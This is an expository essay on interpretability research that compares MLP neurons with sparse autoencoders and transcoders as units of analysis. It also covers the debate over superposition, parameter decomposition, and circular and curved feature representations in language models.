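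Some of the best-known comparisons between neurons and autoencoders tested a different dictionary from this one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work on circuits took its "neurons" from the MLP's output, after multiplication by the vectors $w_i$. The coordinates of that output are not a privileged basis, unlike the numbers $a_i$.

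Arora and colleagues repeated the test that Marks and colleagues had used for sparse feature circuits, in which a model has to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made from the $a_i$ were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from output coordinates. Autoencoder latents still did slightly better when the team estimated each unit's effect by averaging gradients at ten points. The team then switched to a single gradient through a version of the model whose non-linear steps they had replaced with linear ones. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, which puts neurons level with latents, even though the latent circuits could include the autoencoder's error terms.

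Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for all but one group. Across 50 such questions, turning a single "say a capital" neuron up or down could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Still, 257 neurons is a lot to read for one short question, which they list as a limitation.

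### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

In October 2026, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he and others misread it.

The main evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the image classifier InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads that combination of neurons. He knows of no other published circuit that fits this pattern of storing a feature and reading it later.

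InceptionV1's last layer was also notorious for neurons that nobody could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which made late layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made those layers look worse. He found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things as they should have if those networks relied on superposition.

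This is good evidence about InceptionV1, and it removes one of the observations that had made superposition in real networks seem likely. It doesn't affect the toy models, which show only that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Older evidence also counts against using neurons as the unit of analysis in image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components. AlexNet is an old design too, so Cammarata could give the same answer, but testing it would require retraining AlexNet.

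A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that two features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with the neurons. If a layer has two neurons, and one feature points northeast and the other southeast, both neurons respond to both features even though there are as many neurons as features.

For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. From audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons by its most generous measure, so either the models or the tools have changed a lot.

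He attributes much of what looks like a mixture to neurons broadening what they respond to during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it responded to two unrelated things. He calls this process recursive generalization and describes the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

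### How many neurons a prediction needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports the measurements, which were made on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

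A 2.9% rise in loss is small, but it can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. In the made-up model from the discussion of autoencoders, where the loss is 2.0 and falls by 0.2 for every tenfold increase in training compute, it would be like losing about half the compute. That still compares well with the GPT-4 autoencoder, which had an effect equivalent to losing 90% of the compute when inserted at a single layer, while Tigges and colleagues removed neurons in every layer at once.

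*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objected that these numbers come from only part of one model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

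They then held the rise in loss at 2.9% and counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needs per token. Within a model family, larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total.

| Family of dense models | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
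| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, the share is 21.5%, or 286,000 neurons. That is too many descriptions for a person to read to understand one token. It averages about 4,600 neurons in each of the model's 62 layers, while a typical autoencoder activates about a hundred latents, though it usually increases the loss more.

This does not contradict the circuits of 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Those circuits had to preserve only the model's preference between two forms of a verb, and most of what a model does on a token does not affect that preference. A complete account of a prediction involves many more neurons than the answer to such a narrow question.

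The critics also suggest that a neuron in a mixture-of-experts model may look more selective than it is, because it receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. When they grouped tokens by k-means instead of by the router in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

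### What counts as one job

Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They group the neuron's activations into "modes" by these connections, rather than by whether the texts that activate it seem similar. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The paper's appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

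They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. When a neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible simulation of this kind. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

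I think the 95% is the weakest of these results, because the other passages were random. Even a crude label can score perfectly against random sentences, as the example of "the word stop" showed. It is harder to get the simulation result with a vague description, because the simulation has to reproduce the neuron's behaviour token by token. That result also measures the effect on the model.

All three results hold best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is a reasonable argument for concentrating on those activations. Cammarata accepts that his 90% depends on where he sets the cutoff. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. These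 weaker responses are at least related to each neuron's main subject.

But many weak activations can matter together. In the largest Gemma 3 model, a pruned network has to keep about a fifth of the neurons on each token to stay within 2.9%, and they can't all be near the top of their range. The weaker activations may be the hard ones to interpret.

Whether a neuron has a single function also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it a clear example of a polysemantic neuron, but its output adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

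Shone and Dunlap therefore read the output vectors, using the Jacobian lens to turn them into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Moving a neuron's output to another layer usually left its meaning roughly the same, which is evidence against each layer having its own code. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

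The 1% figure is impressive, though it measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that writes only one thing may still activate for several unrelated reasons, and an auditor who wants to know *why* a model mentioned John needs to tell those reasons apart. The lens also gives only words, so it may miss any part of a vector that doesn't correspond to a word.

### Neurons against transcoders

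A learned dictionary might be even more readable than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the two on fairly equal terms in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the few dozen strongest neurons on each token, counted each pole of a neuron as a separate unit, and compared these units with public transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP.

| Test | Result |
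|---|---|
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoders clearly better |
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons better, once a trained linear map corrects the pruned output |
| Probing on 113 labelled tasks | Neurons equal or better for all eight transcoders tested |
| Firing on one particular two-word phrase | Transcoders 75.6% of phrases, neurons close to 0% |
| Readability of the strongest activations | About equal |
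| Readability across the whole range | Transcoders better |

The test on two-word phrases shows how a good probing score can mislead. The best neuron for a phrase separated texts with and without it almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the phrase almost never appeared in the text that activated the neuron most, so the neuron correlated with the phrase without representing it. Transcoders, which have many more units, had latents for most of these phrases. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons, had neurons for 20.1% of them.

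More surprisingly, many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a latent as a copy if its encoder row and its atom both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, copies make up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. They are active so often that they account for 58 to 83% of all latent activity.

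Latents that copy neurons are also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders from different random starts, as Paulo and Belrose had done. With 32,000 latents, the two runs shared about 9,800, and 78% of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, they shared 22,000, only about twice as many from a dictionary thirty times larger. The layer has 20,480 neuron poles, so Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that larger transcoders will find much that is both stable and new.

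The reported results leave some room for disagreement, because fewer than half of the shared latents in the largest transcoder were copies of single neurons. The other roughly 11,500 appeared in two separate runs but do not match any single neuron, and nobody has yet worked out what they are.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the derivatives of the MLP and the transcoder, measuring for each token whether a small change in the input would change both outputs in the same way. The similarity was only about 0.3 for the full transcoder, the same for the copies alone, and 0.05 for the remaining latents. This suggests that the remaining latents help to reproduce the output without following the MLP's own calculation. However, the MLP's derivative is itself a sum over neurons, and the test covers one layer in isolation, so it can't detect whether later layers use some blend of four neurons as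 a single unit.

In the same study, for example, three neurons in layer 22 were active when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", and each also responded to other things. The transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shafran and colleagues' semi-NMF, which groups neurons that are active together, can also find such combinations without training a large dictionary.

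A transcoder's final latents can depend as much on its initialization as on its training. In the TopK runs, latents that were not copies stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, as did most atoms in one of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders. In a JumpReLU run, most active latents moved a long way. When the team initialized the encoder with the neurons' directions instead, the share of latents whose encoder rows resembled a neuron (similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss in less time.

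### Where neurons stop

The case for neurons applies to MLPs, but not to a transformer's attention modules or residual stream. Unlike MLPs, attention modules have no step that acts on each coordinate separately, so their outputs have no natural units. The residual stream has no natural units either, and it carries the output of hundreds of thousands of neurons in a few thousand dimensions.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has much more need for compression and superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If so, both camps are partly right, since an autoencoder trained on the residual stream addresses a real problem, while one trained on an MLP may mostly rediscover neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results should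 not count against residual stream autoencoders, which they did not study.

The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire papers, testingthewaters (2026) argued that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour and that ordinary text is a poor test of this. They asked for results on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to make models malfunction, and jailbreaks. A description that fits a neuron on web pages may fail on the inputs that worry a safety team. Autoencoders have the same weakness, as shown by the latent for living rooms that failed in French, so this is not a reason to prefer them.

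*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the most practical evidence so far. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly and their output vectors. These neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviour hidden in a model by finetuning.

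Another experiment examined "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. Neurons are a sensible baseline for any new autoencoder because anyone with access to an open model can use them immediately, without labels or a trained dictionary.

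### Splitting the weights

Neurons and latents are both units of activity, which depends on the input as well as the network. Suppose a layer treats recipes and legal contracts the same way. The activations may still form two groups because the words differ, and an autoencoder will then give each group its own latents. An analyst would find a distinction that exists in the text but makes no difference to the layer. In the extreme case, Heap and colleagues got well-labelled latents from random networks, which had learned nothing.

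Supporters of parameter decomposition conclude that researchers should take apart the weights, which stay the same across inputs. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split all of a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. A few components should be enough to reproduce the output on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning roughly that its matrices have low rank.

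A small example shows how these conditions select a split. Take a layer that leaves the east coordinate alone and doubles the north one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both splits add up to the original matrix, and all four pieces have rank one. The input $(3, 0)$ should come out unchanged. With the left-hand split, the second piece outputs zero for this input, so it can be removed. With the right-hand split, the pieces output $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -1.5)$, so both are needed. If most inputs contain only one of the two coordinates, the left-hand split needs fewer pieces per input, so the method favors it.

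The original version was expensive, because every component was as large as the whole network, and it was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use rank-one pieces of single weight matrices instead. For each input, a small network predicts how important each piece is, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

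$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always stays at full strength. A piece with $g = 0$ may end up anywhere between absent and fully present, and the output has to stay the same regardless. A penalty pushes the values of $g$ down as far as this allows. The random numbers make the test strict, because a piece counts as unimportant only if partly removing it does no harm either.

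The pieces must sum to the real weights, so the method can't produce a component that the network lacks. In principle it also covers attention, where analysing neurons doesn't help. But it still depends on data, because researchers measure which pieces matter on a set of inputs. If the inputs in the example always contained both coordinates, neither split would save anything. The 2025 papers tested the idea on small artificial networks with known mechanisms, which are far simpler than GPT-4.

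Later work has applied this kind of method to language models. Linsefors notes that VPD, a newer method, found fewer working components in MLPs than there are neurons, whereas heavy superposition should have produced more. I think this is only weak evidence against heavy superposition, since a decomposition can also have few components because it merged separate ones, as K-SVD did when it started with a badly placed atom.

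### Circles and curves

A feature may also need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Number the days from 0 to 6, and day $k$ sits at

$$\bigl(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\bigr).$$

Arranging the days in a circle makes it easy to work out which day comes two days after Saturday. Moving forward two days means rotating by two sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day, even when the count runs into the next week. A single direction can't do this, because it would place the days along a line, with two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

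Any two numbers can be plotted in a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition of a multi-dimensional feature that excludes ordinary pairs of features. They call a feature irreducible if it cannot be split into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. The circle meets this definition, since knowing one coordinate of a day narrows down the other. They also changed the position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions about dates, and the answers changed to match.

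A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a circle but handles it poorly. Its coefficients can't be negative, so it needs at least three atoms to cover the plane, for example at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A point at 60 degrees then takes one unit of each of its two neighbours, for an L1 penalty of 2. With an atom at 60 degrees, the penalty would be only 1. The penalty therefore favours a separate atom for every day, and an analyst gets seven latents called "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. These labels are accurate, but they leave out the order of the days, which the model uses in its calculations.

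The atoms keep their positions, so the information about the circle is preserved. On a perfect circle, neighbouring days of the week have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping similar autoencoder atoms and plotting what each group reconstructed, so the dictionary helped them find a shape it could not represent directly.

In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a more elaborate case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model can continue text that has line breaks at a fixed width, which requires it to track how many characters are already on the line. It represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. A straight line would leave neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart, and a separate perpendicular direction for every count would require far too many dimensions. Attention heads rotate the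 curve so that the current count lines up with the line width, which lets the model determine whether the next word fits.

Each latent for this task responded to a range of counts, marking one stretch of the curve. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar latents in Gemma 3 4B, and seven of the eight clear examples in one layer followed the response of a single neuron. They also examined addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons in one layer write wave-like patterns into a small shared space. Removing the transcoder latents that copy these neurons cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So the model uses these neurons, and each covers one stretch of a shape. Someone who examined them one at a time would have a list of number ranges and would still have to work out that the ranges form a curve.

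### Each design finds the shapes it assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) uses the design of an autoencoder's encoder to predict which shapes the autoencoder will miss. The paper shows that every common encoder computes a linear function of the activation and then projects the result onto a set of allowed codes. Encoders differ in which codes they allow, so they also differ in the regions of activation space where a latent can be active.

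With a ReLU encoder, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. Suppose three concepts produce activations near $(1, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. No ReLU latent can be active for the middle concept alone, because the middle point is the average of the outer two, and a linear function that exceeds a threshold at the middle point must also exceed it at at least one of the outer points. JumpReLU has the same limitation.

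TopK makes the latents compete, which gives it more complicated regions, but it allows the same number of active latents for every input. That suits concepts that all need about the same number of dimensions. If one concept is a single direction and another fills a ten-dimensional space, no value of $k$ is right for both.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these failures on artificial data and found similar patterns in language and image models. They also built SpaDE, an autoencoder in which a latent's response depends on how close an activation is to a learned point, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE can pick out the middle concept of the three, and it did better on concepts that need different numbers of dimensions. But it too makes assumptions, which suit data that cluster around typical points.

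This is another reason not to rely on agreement between runs of one design. If two runs both find seven separate latents for the days of the week, we still can't tell whether the model represents the days as a circle. Agreement between designs that assume different shapes would be better evidence, but few studies report it.

Arora and colleagues cite the result as a reason to get as much as possible out of neurons before training a dictionary. Like a dictionary feature, a strongly active neuron responds along roughly one direction, so neurons are no better at representing a curve. But when a transcoder breaks a curve into straight pieces, the pieces may come from either the model or the transcoder, whereas pieces found in neurons come from the model itself.
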